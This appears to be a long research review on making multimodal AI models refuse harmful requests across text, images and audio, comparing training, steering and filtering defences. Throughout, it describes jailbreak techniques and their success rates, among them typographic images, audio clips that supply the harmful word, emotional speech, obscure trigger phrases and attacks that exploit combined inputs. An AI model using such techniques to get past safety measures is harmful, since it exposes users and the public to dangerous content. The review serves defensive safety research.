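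Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each model connects images to its backbone. They suggest that InstructBLIP's narrow connection ties images closely to text, so image training carries over well. But image-trained IDEFICS failed to refuse 31.9% of typed questions in one experiment and 4.2% in another, with nominally the same data and setup. With so much variation and only three models, the role of the connection remains uncertain.

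Training only the vision encoder, or only its connection to the language model, on images did not protect against harmful text requests. In LLaVA this was inevitable, because typed requests bypass both parts. Text training barely changed LLaVA's activations for harmful images, although its answers became much safer. This fits a shared refusal mechanism that acts late in the network, after the model has processed the image.

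### New styles of typographic image

A low attack rate on one style of image doesn't guarantee safety on others. Balaji and colleagues gave the text-trained models 90 new typographic images in 11 styles, such as role play and other languages. The models failed to refuse 58% to 69% of them, and Llama Guard judged 16% to 39% of the answers harmful.

The researchers interpret this as a return of behaviour that unlearning had suppressed without removing the knowledge behind it. However, they don't report how the original models responded to these images, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour text training had suppressed. Some images also contained encoded text, which the models may have failed to refuse because they couldn't read it.

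### Choosing which parts to train

CrossInf, the method that Balaji and colleagues propose, trains only the parts of the backbone that seem most relevant to both modalities. It divides the backbone into blocks, each of which is one component of one layer, such as part of the attention mechanism in layer 15. For each block, it calculates gradients, which measure how strongly an example would change the block during training. It does this for harmful examples in the training modality and for a small probe set from the other modality, then computes:

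score = sum of the absolute values in G_probe · C⁻¹ · G_trainᵀ

G_probe and G_train contain the gradients for the two sets, and C adjusts for the typical size of the training gradients. The method trains the highest-scoring 30% or 50% of blocks and freezes the rest. It reduces each gradient to two sizes, so a high score means both sets affect the block strongly, but not necessarily in the same direction.

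The researchers used about 50 probe examples, and scoring the blocks added less than 9% to the training time. CrossInf never trains on these examples, but a developer still needs some from the other modality.

With CrossInf, the share of typed questions that image-trained LLaVA answered harmfully fell from 13.9% to 1.4%. The share fell from 9.7% to zero for IDEFICS and from 2.8% to zero for InstructBLIP. But LLaVA did not refuse more often. The share of its answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%, and some of these answers just repeated the question or the phrase "I don't know". Such answers are safer than harmful ones but worse than a clear refusal.

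On the new typographic images, Llama Guard classified almost no answers as harmful at any setting, but the share of requests the models didn't refuse depended heavily on how many blocks the method trained. The best setting for each model lowered this share to 47% in LLaVA, 13% in InstructBLIP and 4% in IDEFICS, although the researchers picked these settings using the test results. At the settings used in their main experiments, the method clearly beat ordinary unlearning only in IDEFICS, where the share was 22% compared with 64%. The share was 63% compared with 69% in LLaVA, and 63% compared with 58% in InstructBLIP.

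### Does the typed question give away the harm?

Many image benchmarks make text training look better than it is, because the typed question already reveals the harm. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a safety classifier on four benchmarks with and without the images. In JailbreakV, the classifier flagged 65.4% of the image-text pairs, and it flagged nearly all of these again when given only the text. The difference between the two rates was under one percentage point in all four benchmarks. A model could therefore do well by refusing harmful text without using the image.

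JailbreakV was also the source of Balaji and colleagues' image training data, so their image-trained models had probably seen many harmful questions in text. Training on images whose harm is purely visual might protect even less against harmful text prompts.

Hu and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,241 pairs in which the question sounds harmless and the risk comes from the picture. One question asks about getting fast results with "this equipment", and the image shows drugs and syringes. We can use their results to estimate how much of the benefit of multimodal training a developer gets from text alone:

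transfer share = gain from text training ÷ gain from multimodal training

The table shows the share of safe answers, which include refusals and answers with a warning. Both kinds of training fine-tune the model on example answers.

| Model | No safety training | Text training | Multimodal training | Transfer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 8.7% | 14.7% | 28.0% | 31% |
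| Qwen2-VL-7B | 13.8% | 67.4% | 78.4% | 83% |

Text training is clearly not enough for the LLaVA models tested here, but it provides most of the gain in Qwen2-VL. Some of that gain could be general caution, which the benchmark can't detect because it has no safe pairs to reveal over-refusal. In a smaller test, Qwen2-VL without safety training gave safe answers 29.5% of the time when the researchers removed the image, compared with 16% when they kept it.

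A written safety instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers to 44.5% on a subset of 500 pairs, more than any kind of training achieved on the full set. Writing an instruction takes much less work than collecting images, but it may increase over-refusal, as a similar instruction did in Feng and colleagues' audio tests.

Hu and colleagues also found that text unlearning made LLaVA-1.5-7B repeat itself so much that it scored zero on both MME and MM-Vet. Chakraborty and colleagues had found no loss of accuracy on visual questions, perhaps because their test needs only short answers. Fine-tuning on text refusals preserved most of the model's ability, so it is a safer default than unlearning.

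### Synthetic examples for a missing modality

Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, found a way to train on harmful images, videos and sounds without collecting or generating any. SEA starts with the vectors that an encoder produces for a blank image, a blank video or a silent clip. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts these vectors, E, to minimise:

loss = −½ [log P(content description | E) + log P(style description | E)]

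The content description names a harmful activity or product taken from a text dataset, and the style description adds variety. At the end, the model describes E as if it showed the harmful activity, although no such picture or recording exists. The researchers then pair E with a neutral question and a refusal, and fine-tune the model on these examples. Each example takes at most 24 seconds to make on a single consumer graphics card.

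The table gives average attack success rates on tests where the typed text is neutral and the other modality supplies the harmful content. The third column of figures gives the rates after training on images, videos or speech made by generative models.

| Test | No safety training | Text training | Generated media | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40.1% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
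| Video, Qwen2-VL-7B | 44.0% or 68.3% | 10.1% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Audio, Qwen2-Audio | 29.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% | 1.8% |

The video row has two starting rates because the paper's tables give different figures. The transfer share for text training, measured against training on generated media, is 65% for images and 42% for audio.

Text training worked better than training on generated speech when the recording contained the whole request. It lowered Qwen2-Audio's attack rate from 7.7% to 4.8%, while speech training left it at 7.8%. Many text jailbreaks also still work when spoken, and both findings suggest that models treat fully spoken requests much like typed ones. Speech data seems to matter more when the model has to combine a short recording with typed text.

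SEA's results may be partly due to the wording of its training questions, which begin by saying that the image shows an activity or a product. The image benchmark uses very similar phrases, but text training did not, so SEA models could have learned to refuse the phrase itself. A fairer test would use the same wording with harmless pictures.

SEA fine-tuning also lowered LLaVA's MME score from 1,486 to 1,114, although text training lowered it almost as much. Training the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers instead gave a score of 1,463, but the average attack rate, including text-only attacks, was 10.0%, compared with 1.9% after SEA fine-tuning.

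### One safety decision for every modality

A developer may also be able to get more protection from the same text data by changing what the model learns to do with it. Kumar, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multimodal Safety via Conditional Decoding*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni to label a request safe or unsafe before answering it:

P(label and answer) = P(label | request) × P(answer | label, request)

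The CASA method adds an attention module that compares the request's activations with those for a written warning about malicious content in text, audio or images. The module produces a number v between 0 and 1, then multiplies the model's score for the unsafe label by v and its score for the safe label by 1 − v. The researchers trained the system on about 6,200 harmful and 10,000 harmless questions, all typed.

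The table compares attack success rates for CASA and for ordinary fine-tuning on text. In the audio attack, a recording supplies the harmful word that completes a typed question.

| Model and training | JailbreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Audio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no added training | 36.8% | 37.7% | 81.3% |
| 3B, ordinary text fine-tuning | 7.9% | 14.9% | 71.0% |
| 3B, CASA without the attention module | 13.2% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
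| 3B, CASA | 4.6% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| 7B, no added training | 37.9% | 38.1% | 64.2% |
| 7B, ordinary text fine-tuning | 7.5% | 8.8% | 25.0% |
| 7B, CASA | 0.7% | 9.0% | 1.1% |

Ordinary text training protected the smaller model against image attacks but barely against the audio attack. CASA almost eliminated successful audio attacks without any audio training, so a lack of audio examples can't have been the only problem. The attention module accounts for most of this improvement. These results fit the earlier evidence that models often detect harm but fail to act on it.

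CASA did not reduce general ability on MME, but Kumar and colleagues did not test it on harmless requests that look or sound dangerous. They also limited their work to openly harmful requests, so CASA might do worse on pairs like those in VLSBench.

### When refusal training leaves images available

Safety training on text may not stop a model from producing forbidden content in another modality. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) studied models that generate both images and text. ChatGPT-5 got about 6% of the details wrong when it drew nine famous film posters from memory, and 45% wrong when it described them in words. A model's visual knowledge may therefore be hard to access through text.

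To test the effect on safety, the researchers taught Janus-Pro 7B to associate an obscure phrase with pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for forbidden content. They then trained it on text to refuse requests for such pictures. The model refused 89% of requests that used ordinary words but only 24% of those that used the obscure phrase. It could still draw feet accurately when the researchers bypassed the refusal and made it start an image directly.

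The experiment is mainly evidence that refusal training can leave the underlying ability intact, so a developer whose model generates images should check the images as well as the requests. It doesn't show a failure to transfer refusals from text inputs to image inputs, because both kinds of request were typed. A text-only model might also miss an unfamiliar code word.

### When is text data enough?

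Text data is a sensible starting point because it is cheap and covers many kinds of harm. It is probably enough when the user types or speaks the harmful words in full, provided that tests in the other modality confirm this. If refusals don't carry over, the developer could try a method like CASA on the same text before paying for new data.

Image or audio data is worthwhile when the danger is visible only in a picture or when a recording supplies the harmful part of an innocent-looking question. Developers also need audio examples for requests that become risky because of the speaker's voice. Synthetic examples like SEA's could reduce the cost, but they depend on what the model has already learned, so they are least likely to help with harms it can't identify, such as a threat in a local dialect.

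The developer should look at the remaining failures as well as how much of the safety gain transfers. On VLSBench, text training gave Qwen2-VL 83% of the gain from multimodal training, but a third of its answers were still unsafe. Multimodal training left 22% unsafe, so adding images would not have solved the whole problem.

Developers should add image examples to text training rather than replace it, since LLaVA trained on image examples still gave harmful answers to some typed questions. None of these experiments varied the mix of text, images and audio while keeping the total number of examples fixed, so they don't show which ratio is best. A developer could test this by training copies of a model on the same number of examples, with 0%, 10% and 30% of them in the weaker modality, and comparing attack success rates and over-refusal.

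## How strong should the correction be for each modality?

Developers should calibrate a safety correction separately for text, images and audio, and vary its strength with each input. Using equal strength everywhere is simpler, but in the experiments so far it has protected some modalities less than others or made models refuse harmless requests. Most of the evidence concerns steering, because a developer can change its strength without retraining the model. No study described here compares equal, per-modality and per-input strength on the same model, so the evidence for varying it by input comes from partial comparisons.

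### Three ways to set the strength

With x for an activation and r̂ for the refusal direction, as before, the three designs are:

Equal strength: x′ = x + c r̂

Strength per modality: x′ = x + c_m r̂

Strength per input: x′ = x + c · g(x) · r̂

Here c is a constant, c_m is a constant for modality m, and g(x) is a detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how risky the input is.

The difference matters most when less of the harmful meaning gets through in one modality. Suppose harmful text sits at +2 on the refusal axis and harmless text at −1, as in the earlier worked example, but harmful images sit at −1 and harmless ones at −2. The model refuses anything above 0. In the last column, the detector gives harmful inputs a risk of 0.9 and harmless ones 0.2.

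| Request | No correction | Add 1.5 to everything | Add 1.5 to images only | Add 3 × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | +2 | +3.5 | +2 | +4.7 |
| Harmless text | −1 | +0.5 (wrong) | −1 | −0.4 |
| Harmful image | −1 (wrong) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.7 |
| Harmless image | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

A constant correction for images gets all four requests right, but harmful and harmless images stay only 1 unit apart, so small variations between pictures would cause mistakes. The risk-based correction widens that gap to 3.1 units, but it depends entirely on the detector. If the detector gave the harmful image a risk of 0.2, the image would end up at −0.4 and the model would answer.

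### What happens as the strength rises

Stronger steering makes a model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. In the text-only experiments of Joad and colleagues, both refusal rates rose with steering strength until they levelled off near the maximum. Steering directions computed from safety refusals reached that point at lower strengths than directions computed from other refusals, such as those for questions with missing information. At high strength, the directions had almost the same effect. At moderate strength, some increased refusals of harmful requests with less effect on harmless ones. A developer who tests only a strong correction could therefore miss the setting that best separates the two.

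Foo and Lee measured the strength of a correction in units of the distance between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless recordings. Adding one unit at layer 16 of Qwen2.5-Omni while the model processed harmless recordings raised the refusal margin by 7.24, which multiplies the odds of a refusal opener by about 1,400. Adding a random direction instead lowered the margin by 0.24. Applying a full unit to every spoken request would probably be far too strong a correction.

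A stronger correction isn't always safer, either. Yu and colleagues varied how much their SafeNexus amplifier boosts the safety neurons that text, images and audio share. When requests to Qwen2.5-Omni combined all three, attacks succeeded less often as the boost rose to threefold, but beyond that both safety and general accuracy got worse. So a developer can't count on fixing the weakest modality by making the same correction stronger.

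### Speech-derived vectors that made models less safe

A developer also needs a direction that works in the modality being corrected, and two studies appear to disagree about whether one can be computed from speech. Foo and Lee found that a direction fitted on speech controlled refusal in Qwen2.5-Omni. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *SARSteer* that steering with vectors computed from speech made audio models give more harmful answers.

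Lin and colleagues started from 100 pairs of spoken requests with similar wording, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one. They computed two vectors:

harmless-minus-harmful = mean activation on harmless requests − mean activation on harmful requests

refused-minus-answered = mean activation on harmful requests the model refused − mean activation on those it answered

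They scaled each vector by 0.1 and added it to the activations while the model wrote its answer. The table gives attack success rates on spoken versions of FigStep requests, including the rates for SARSteer, the method they propose instead.

| Model | No defence | Harmless-minus-harmful | Refused-minus-answered | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% | 84.0% | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% | 72.4% | 30.7% | 10.0% |
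| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0% | 58.8% | 52.3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 7.2% | 62.8% | 15.2% | 5.2% |
| Voxtral | 34.0% | 50.8% | 26.8% | 30.0% |

The sign of the harmless-minus-harmful vector probably explains its results. Foo and Lee's direction is harmful minus harmless, so Lin and colleagues' vector points the opposite way. Adding it makes a harmful request look more harmless to the model, so we should expect more harmful answers. The rise in harmful answers across all five models is therefore some evidence that speech-derived directions influence refusal. Subtracting the vector would be an easy way to check this explanation.

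The sign can't explain why the refused-minus-answered vector raised attack success in four of the five models, because that vector already points towards refusal. One possible cause is that Lin and colleagues identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "avoid" and "It's important to note", which also appear in helpful answers. In Qwen2-Audio, 62.0% of the answers to harmful requests counted as refusals by this method and 51.6% counted as successful attacks, so at least 13.6% counted as both. If the 100 training pairs had the same problem, the vector would partly reflect cautious phrasing, or the subjects that prompted it, instead of refusal.

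Lin and colleagues blame the way models represent speech. In Qwen2-Audio, harmful and harmless speech form separate clusters from the earliest layers, whereas harmful and harmless text overlap at first and separate later. They argue that this leaves no usable path from one group to the other in speech. Their numerical evidence is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the patterns of similarity within two sets of activations. CKA between harmful and harmless inputs was 0.06 for speech and 0.67 for text. But CKA subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, so it can't measure the difference between the averages, which is what a steering vector uses. Clear separation also shouldn't prevent steering. Foo and Lee could separate harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly at every backbone layer they tested, and changing layer 16 still had a large effect. A low CKA score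 could mean that the pairs differ in many unrelated ways, in which case one average vector would describe them poorly.

The tests differ in other ways too. Foo and Lee mostly removed a direction at one layer and measured the first token, while Lin and colleagues steered throughout the answer and judged the complete text. Foo and Lee's harmless prompts came from templates, which inflated their effect, whereas Lin and colleagues matched the wording closely. Researchers could settle the matter by computing both kinds of direction from the same recordings, adding them to Qwen2.5-Omni with the same sign and at the same layer, and measuring both outcomes. Until then, there is not enough evidence to claim that speech cannot provide a steering direction.

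### One strength, different effects

SARSteer takes its direction from a written refusal. The researchers run each harmful recording twice, once with the usual written instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to it. The vector is the average difference:

v = mean activation with the refusal added − mean activation without it

The recording is the same in both runs, so most of what is specific to its sound should cancel out. The method still needs harmful recordings, although it needs only 100 or fewer. Before steering, the researchers remove the part of v that lies along the ten directions in which harmless recordings vary most:

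v′ = v − UUᵀv

where the columns of U are those ten directions. Without this step, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was worse. The full method raised the average of those two rates from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio.

The same steering coefficient can have a strong effect in one model and a negligible one in another. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.1 in every model, and the attack success rate fell by 79% in Qwen2-Audio, 26% in Qwen2.5-Omni and 12% in Voxtral. When they applied the method to typed requests in the text model Qwen2, the success rate on FigStep barely changed, from 10.0% to 10.4%.

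Yu and colleagues tested SARSteer, an audio defence, on images as well as audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, it lowered the success rate of image attacks from 51.2% to 22.2% and of audio attacks from 23.2% to 8.2%. In VITA-1.5, it barely changed the success rates on the same two tests, although it lowered the success rate of JALMBench's audio attacks from 63.8% to 48.0%.

The two studies also differ on how often the model refuses harmless requests. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Omni with SARSteer refused only 0.8% of harmless spoken requests. Yu and colleagues found that SARSteer raised the same model's refusals of harmless typed prompts from 41.3% to 59.3%. Their prompts contained misleading signs of harm, which could account for the difference. A correction strength that suits speech may also be too high for text, but the studies used different requests, so their results can't show whether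 it is. A developer could find out by testing the same harmless requests in typed and spoken form at several correction strengths.

### When a text-derived correction harms image answers

A correction can stop harmful answers to images and still suit them badly. Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025), in *SGM*, studied a method that weakens neurons associated with toxic content. For each neuron, they calculate the AUROC, a, with which its activity distinguishes toxic examples from harmless ones. If a is above 0.5, they multiply the neuron's activity by:

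λ = 2(1 − a)

A neuron with a = 0.75 keeps half its activity, and one with a = 1 keeps none. The correction's strength therefore varies by neuron but stays the same for every input.

The researchers calibrated one version on text alone and another, SGM, on images with text. They then tested each version on LLaVA-1.5-7B with the same 313 harmful requests, all of which included images.

| Measure | Calibrated on text | Calibrated on images and text |
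|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 6% | 6% |
| Average answer length | 41 tokens | 92 tokens |
| Answers under 50 tokens | 161 | 3 |
| Share of MM-Vet score kept | 78.7% | 92.9% |

Without either correction, the model answered roughly 45% of such requests harmfully, so both versions made it much safer. If a developer had measured only harmful answers, the text version would have looked just as good. Its safety may come partly from its shorter answers, which have less room for harmful content.

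Wang and colleagues suggest that the text-derived correction makes the model stop too early. The chance of stopping before the first word was about 160 times higher, but still only 0.07%, which is too low to explain why half the answers were short. The correction must also shorten answers after they have begun. The comparison doesn't show whether the text-derived correction weakened the wrong neurons or weakened the right ones too much. Testing it at half strength would help separate these explanations.

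Steering can also make a model use the image too little. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering to Say No* that this can happen when steering the later text positions dominates the combined representation. They trained small networks to make vision-language models answer questions on a permitted subject, such as biology, and refuse questions on others. To counter the problem, they also trained the networks to shift activations in a way that matches the shift images produce on their own. When they removed this part of the training and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with blank text, so that only the image could reveal a forbidden subject, refusal scores dropped.

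School subjects are easier to recognise than most visual dangers, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety. But it suggests that strengthening a text-based correction may not help when the danger is only in the picture. The developer may first have to make the correction respond to the picture.

### Steering the text side, the image side or both

Image generators allow a more direct comparison of where to apply a correction. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) steered two text-to-image models, Z-Image and Infinity. They trained a small network to move activations for unsafe prompts towards those for similar safe ones, and applied it to the components that process text, those that process the picture, or both. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that still produced an unsafe picture.

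| Components steered | Z-Image | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Text | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Picture | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| Both | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Steering both modalities worked best only in Infinity, although the researchers conclude that it is the best approach. In Z-Image, steering text alone produced fewer unsafe pictures than steering both, and had almost the same effect on how well pictures matched harmless prompts. The test set contained about 230 unsafe prompts, so the difference between 2.2% and 7.0% is about 11 pictures. The models may differ because Z-Image processes text and picture tokens in a single stream, so a change to the text could carry over to the picture more easily.

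The results for Infinity show why developers shouldn't test corrections only one at a time. Steering the text lowered the unsafe rate by about 1 percentage point and steering the picture raised it by about 1, but steering both lowered it by 27. A developer who tested each correction separately would probably have discarded both. The researchers used the same strength in all three tests of each model, so steering only the text or only the picture might have worked better at a different strength.

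These results concern parts of a model that always receives text, not requests in different modalities. They are still relevant to choosing strengths because two corrections can interact, so the strengths that work best together may differ from those that work best alone.

The experiment also includes an extreme case of overcorrection. A simpler steering method, applied to every prompt, removed all unsafe pictures from Infinity's output. But the score for how well its pictures matched harmless prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.07, which Chrabąszcz and colleagues describe as essentially noise.

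### Setting the strength by estimated risk

The strongest evidence for varying the strength by input is how much it reduces over-refusal. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests of configurable refusal, steering without protection for permitted questions made the model refuse 95.0% of questions on forbidden subjects and 97.0% of questions on permitted ones. Adding that protection, which includes a gate that learns to leave permitted questions alone, reduced refusals of permitted questions to 0.5% and kept refusals of forbidden questions at 95.0%.

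During training, one term keeps the average corrections for forbidden and permitted questions at right angles, so that the network can't learn to apply the same correction to every question. Without this term, refusals of permitted questions rose to between 80.5% and 100% across six subjects. The gate in AEGIS, which scales a correction by a harm score, had a similar but smaller benefit on harmless speech.

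*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) applies the idea to omni-models and traces their weakness to refusal vectors that shrink in the middle layers. A shorter vector means that refused and accepted requests are closer together on average, so later layers receive a weaker signal for telling them apart. The study also finds a refusal direction that stays the same across modalities.

OmniSteer, the defence that the study proposes, extracts that direction using singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that best accounts for a set of vectors. For example, if the refusal vectors for text, audio and images were (4, 1), (3, −1) and (1, 0), the best common direction would be almost exactly (1, 0). The three vectors point roughly in that direction but differ in length, so the common direction needs a different strength for each modality. Small adapters then set the strength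 for each input.

OmniSteer raised the refusal rate for harmful inputs from 69.9% to 91.2% and largely preserved the models' general abilities. These results support combining a shared direction with a variable strength. But a single rate for all harmful inputs doesn't show which modalities improved or whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

*Automating Steering for Safe Multimodal Large Language Models*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, proposes AutoSteer, which separates detection from correction. AutoSteer selects the layer that best distinguishes safe inputs from unsafe ones, uses a probe there to estimate the chance of a toxic answer, and activates a small refusal component only when the probe detects a risk. Risk-adaptive steering for vision-language models first rewrites the query to draw the model's attention to the risky parts of the image, then estimates the risk and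 uses it to set the strength of the correction. The rewriting step suits images, where harm is often harder to detect from activations than in text.

A fixed strength for each modality can also be too coarse because inputs vary within a modality. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured how far speech lay along a refusal direction in Qwen2-Audio. Neutral speech averaged +0.42, fast speech −0.18 and panicked speech −0.31. A correction of 0.60 would restore fast speech to the neutral level but leave panicked speech 0.13 short. Panicked speech would need 0.73, and applying that correction to all speech would push neutral speech well past its normal position.

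These measurements are exploratory, and the study mentions other possible explanations, such as that emotional speech differs from the training data. Lin and colleagues found that accent, volume and laughter made little difference to the same model's safety. But only 3 of their 200 requests succeeded even without a defence, so their test had little chance of detecting an effect.

Each modality still needs calibration when the strength is set by risk. If a modality offset shifts a detector's scores, a threshold chosen on text could miss harmful speech or flag harmless pictures. MARS and ReGap address part of this problem by correcting for the average shift that non-text inputs cause. A developer can first measure and subtract the offset, then use the estimated risk to set the strength of the remaining correction.

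### A worked allocation

The best division of effort also depends on which attacks a developer expects. Yu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-Omni on Omni-SafetyBench illustrate this. The ProEAT defence trains a model on attacks, and the SafeNexus amplifier applies the same boost to every input. The last two rows are calculated from the first four.

| Input | No defence | ProEAT | Amplifier |
|---|---|---|---|
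| Text | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Text and image | 51.2% | 22.0% | 12.2% |
| Text and audio | 23.2% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
| All three | 40.0% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| Attacker picks the weakest | 51.2% | 22.0% | 12.6% |
| Assumed mix of attacks | 27.2% | 7.5% | 8.6% |

The amplifier is a better choice than ProEAT because an attacker who knows the model's weak points will choose the kind of input that works most often. Against ProEAT, that is text with an image, which succeeds 22.0% of the time. Against the amplifier, it is text, image and audio together, which succeeds 12.6% of the time.

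Now suppose that attackers don't adapt, and that 10% of attacks use text, 10% text with an image, 60% text with audio and 20% all three. This might describe a voice assistant that people rarely use with a camera. The averages are:

ProEAT: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 22.0 + 0.6 × 5.6 + 0.2 × 9.6 = 7.5

Amplifier: 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 12.2 + 0.6 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 12.6 = 8.6

ProEAT now wins because it is better against the audio attacks that dominate the mix. But if the share of attacks with images rose from 10% to about 19%, and the share with audio fell by the same amount, the two defences would tie. With equal shares of all four kinds, the amplifier would win by 8.3% to 9.4%.

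ProEAT's 1.1-point lead in the averages could also be chance. The lead is about the size of its standard error, if each rate comes from the 500 requests that Yu and colleagues set aside for testing and we treat the two defences' results as independent. On the same assumptions, the amplifier's 9.4-point lead against an attacker who picks the weakest input is about four times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be chance.

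A developer using ProEAT who expects attackers to adapt should work only on images until their rate falls from 22.0% to 9.6%, because improving anything else would leave the attacker's best option unchanged. Under the assumed mix, lowering the audio rate by one point reduces the average by 0.6 points, while the same improvement for images reduces it by 0.1. Work on images would then be worthwhile only if the same effort lowered the image rate by at least six times as much as it would lower the audio rate.

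For a public service that accepts every modality, it is safer to plan for an adaptive attacker, because a published weakness can quickly change the mix of modalities. Even the 12.6% may be too low, because an attacker who can try one request in all four forms succeeds if any of them works. That could happen up to 33.2% of the time if the amplifier's failures never overlapped.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, their calibrator, which trains the shared neurons, had lower attack rates than ProEAT and the amplifier on all four kinds of input, with 11.2% for the weakest and 3.9% for the assumed mix. The choice between those two defences matters only if the calibrator is unavailable.

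### Adding the cost of over-refusal

Attack rates alone favour the strictest defence, so the developer also has to count harmless requests that the model refuses. Let q be the share of all requests that are attacks, and w the harm done by one successful attack, measured in wrongly refused requests. The expected cost per request is:

cost = q × w × attack success rate + (1 − q) × over-refusal rate

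Qwen2.5-Omni refused 41.3% of 300 harmless prompts containing misleading signs of harm when it had no defence, 46.3% with ProEAT and 42.0% with the amplifier. Against an adaptive attacker, the amplifier does better than ProEAT on both measures, so ProEAT would not be the better choice at any value of w.

Under the assumed mix, there is a trade-off. ProEAT prevents about 1.06 more successful attacks per 100 attacks but wrongly refuses 4.3 more of every 100 such harmless prompts. It has the lower cost only if:

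w > (4.3 ÷ 1.06) × (1 − q) ÷ q

If 1% of requests are attacks, a developer should prefer ProEAT only if one successful attack is worse than about 400 wrongful refusals (w above about 400). That is clearly true when the attack produces instructions that could help someone kill many people, but clearly not when it produces a rude joke.

That threshold is too high for ordinary use, because most harmless requests contain nothing that looks dangerous. If 5% of harmless requests resemble the test prompts, and neither defence affects the rest, the threshold falls to about 20. The developer therefore needs to know both how often real users make borderline requests and how often the model refuses them.

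All 300 prompts were typed, so this calculation assumes that each defence causes as much over-refusal with images and audio as with text. The disagreement over SARSteer's side effects in speech and text is a reason to doubt this assumption. A developer should measure over-refusal separately for each modality, weight it by how often people use that modality, and repeat the comparison before choosing a defence.

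## What if the harm appears only when the inputs are combined?

Filters that check text, images and audio separately can't reliably catch harm that depends on the combination, no matter how a developer weights their results. At least one check has to cover all the inputs together. When current models and filters check inputs together, they miss many harmful combinations and flag harmless ones because of a single alarming detail.

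### Two safe inputs that make an unsafe request

*When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photo of two cleaning products, a disinfectant and a toilet cleaner that contains hydrochloric acid. The user's typed request is for help cleaning the bathroom according to the instructions. Neither input is alarming on its own, but mixing the two products releases toxic chlorine gas, so a model that only works out the quantities could poison the user.

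A simpler version has two binary inputs. Let t be 1 if the text says the bucket contains acid cleaner, and let i be 1 if the picture shows bleach that the user wants to add. Then harm = t × i.

| Text mentions acid (t) | Picture shows bleach (i) | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A text filter receives only t, so it has to treat the second and fourth rows alike. An image filter has to treat the third and fourth rows alike. If either filter flags the dangerous request in the fourth row, it also flags a harmless one.

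Adding the two values and flagging totals above 1.5 would solve this case, but that rule is a simple joint check. It also works only if the filters score bleach and acid above zero. If the filters return only "safe" or "unsafe", they label both inputs "safe" in every row, so every row gets the same total whatever the weights.

Weighted totals fail when the harm depends on which text goes with which picture. Suppose that, according to the text, the bucket contains either bleach or acid, and the picture shows a bottle of one or the other. Mixing the two is dangerous in either order, but topping up with the same product is not. To flag only the dangerous pairs, both of their totals must be above the threshold and both harmless totals must be at or below it. This is impossible because the two dangerous totals include the same four scores as the two harmless totals, so both sets have the same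 sum.

A fixed correction for each modality has the same limit, because it moves harmful and harmless pairs by the same amount. Steering inside the backbone can do better if it acts after the model has combined the inputs, since the activation may then represent the pair as a whole.

### Correct about each part, wrong about the pair

Models often miss harm that appears only when inputs are combined. In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026) collected 8,187 real photos, each with a different text, and had people rate each photo, text and pair as safe, borderline or unsafe. In one pair, a photo of a rooftop and a remark about wondering what falling feels like together suggest self-harm.

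When the photo, the text and the pair were all unsafe, models rated about 90% of the pairs correctly. When a safe photo and a safe text made an unsafe pair, they rated 20% to 55% correctly, compared with 33% for guessing among the three ratings. In 34% of the errors on pairs, the model had rated both the photo and the text correctly on their own, so better encoders would not fix those errors.

Telling models to assess the photo, the text and then the two together helped only some of them. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 45.8 to 54.4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 65.3 to 64.3. Both remained well below the human annotators' score of 91.

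### Combining sight, sound and speech

In *MCBench*, Luong, Vu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to omni-models. Each of their 1,196 scenarios has a picture, a sound clip and a spoken remark supplied as text. They wrote the unsafe scenarios as rules of the form "if this condition and that condition, then unsafe", and made a safe version of each by changing one or two conditions. The models had to reason through the inputs and decide whether the situation was safe.

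The best models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models mostly gave the same answer. In scenarios about property damage, OmniVinci recognised 92.6% of the unsafe situations but only 16.6% of the safe ones, an average accuracy of 55%. Making such a model more or less cautious would mainly exchange one kind of error for the other.

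The models' reasoning mentioned fewer than half of the conditions that determined the right answer. For example, the models described a "professional office setting" when the important detail was that an interview had ended abruptly. The exact shares are uncertain because GPT-4o judged which conditions the reasoning covered, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa of 0.52).

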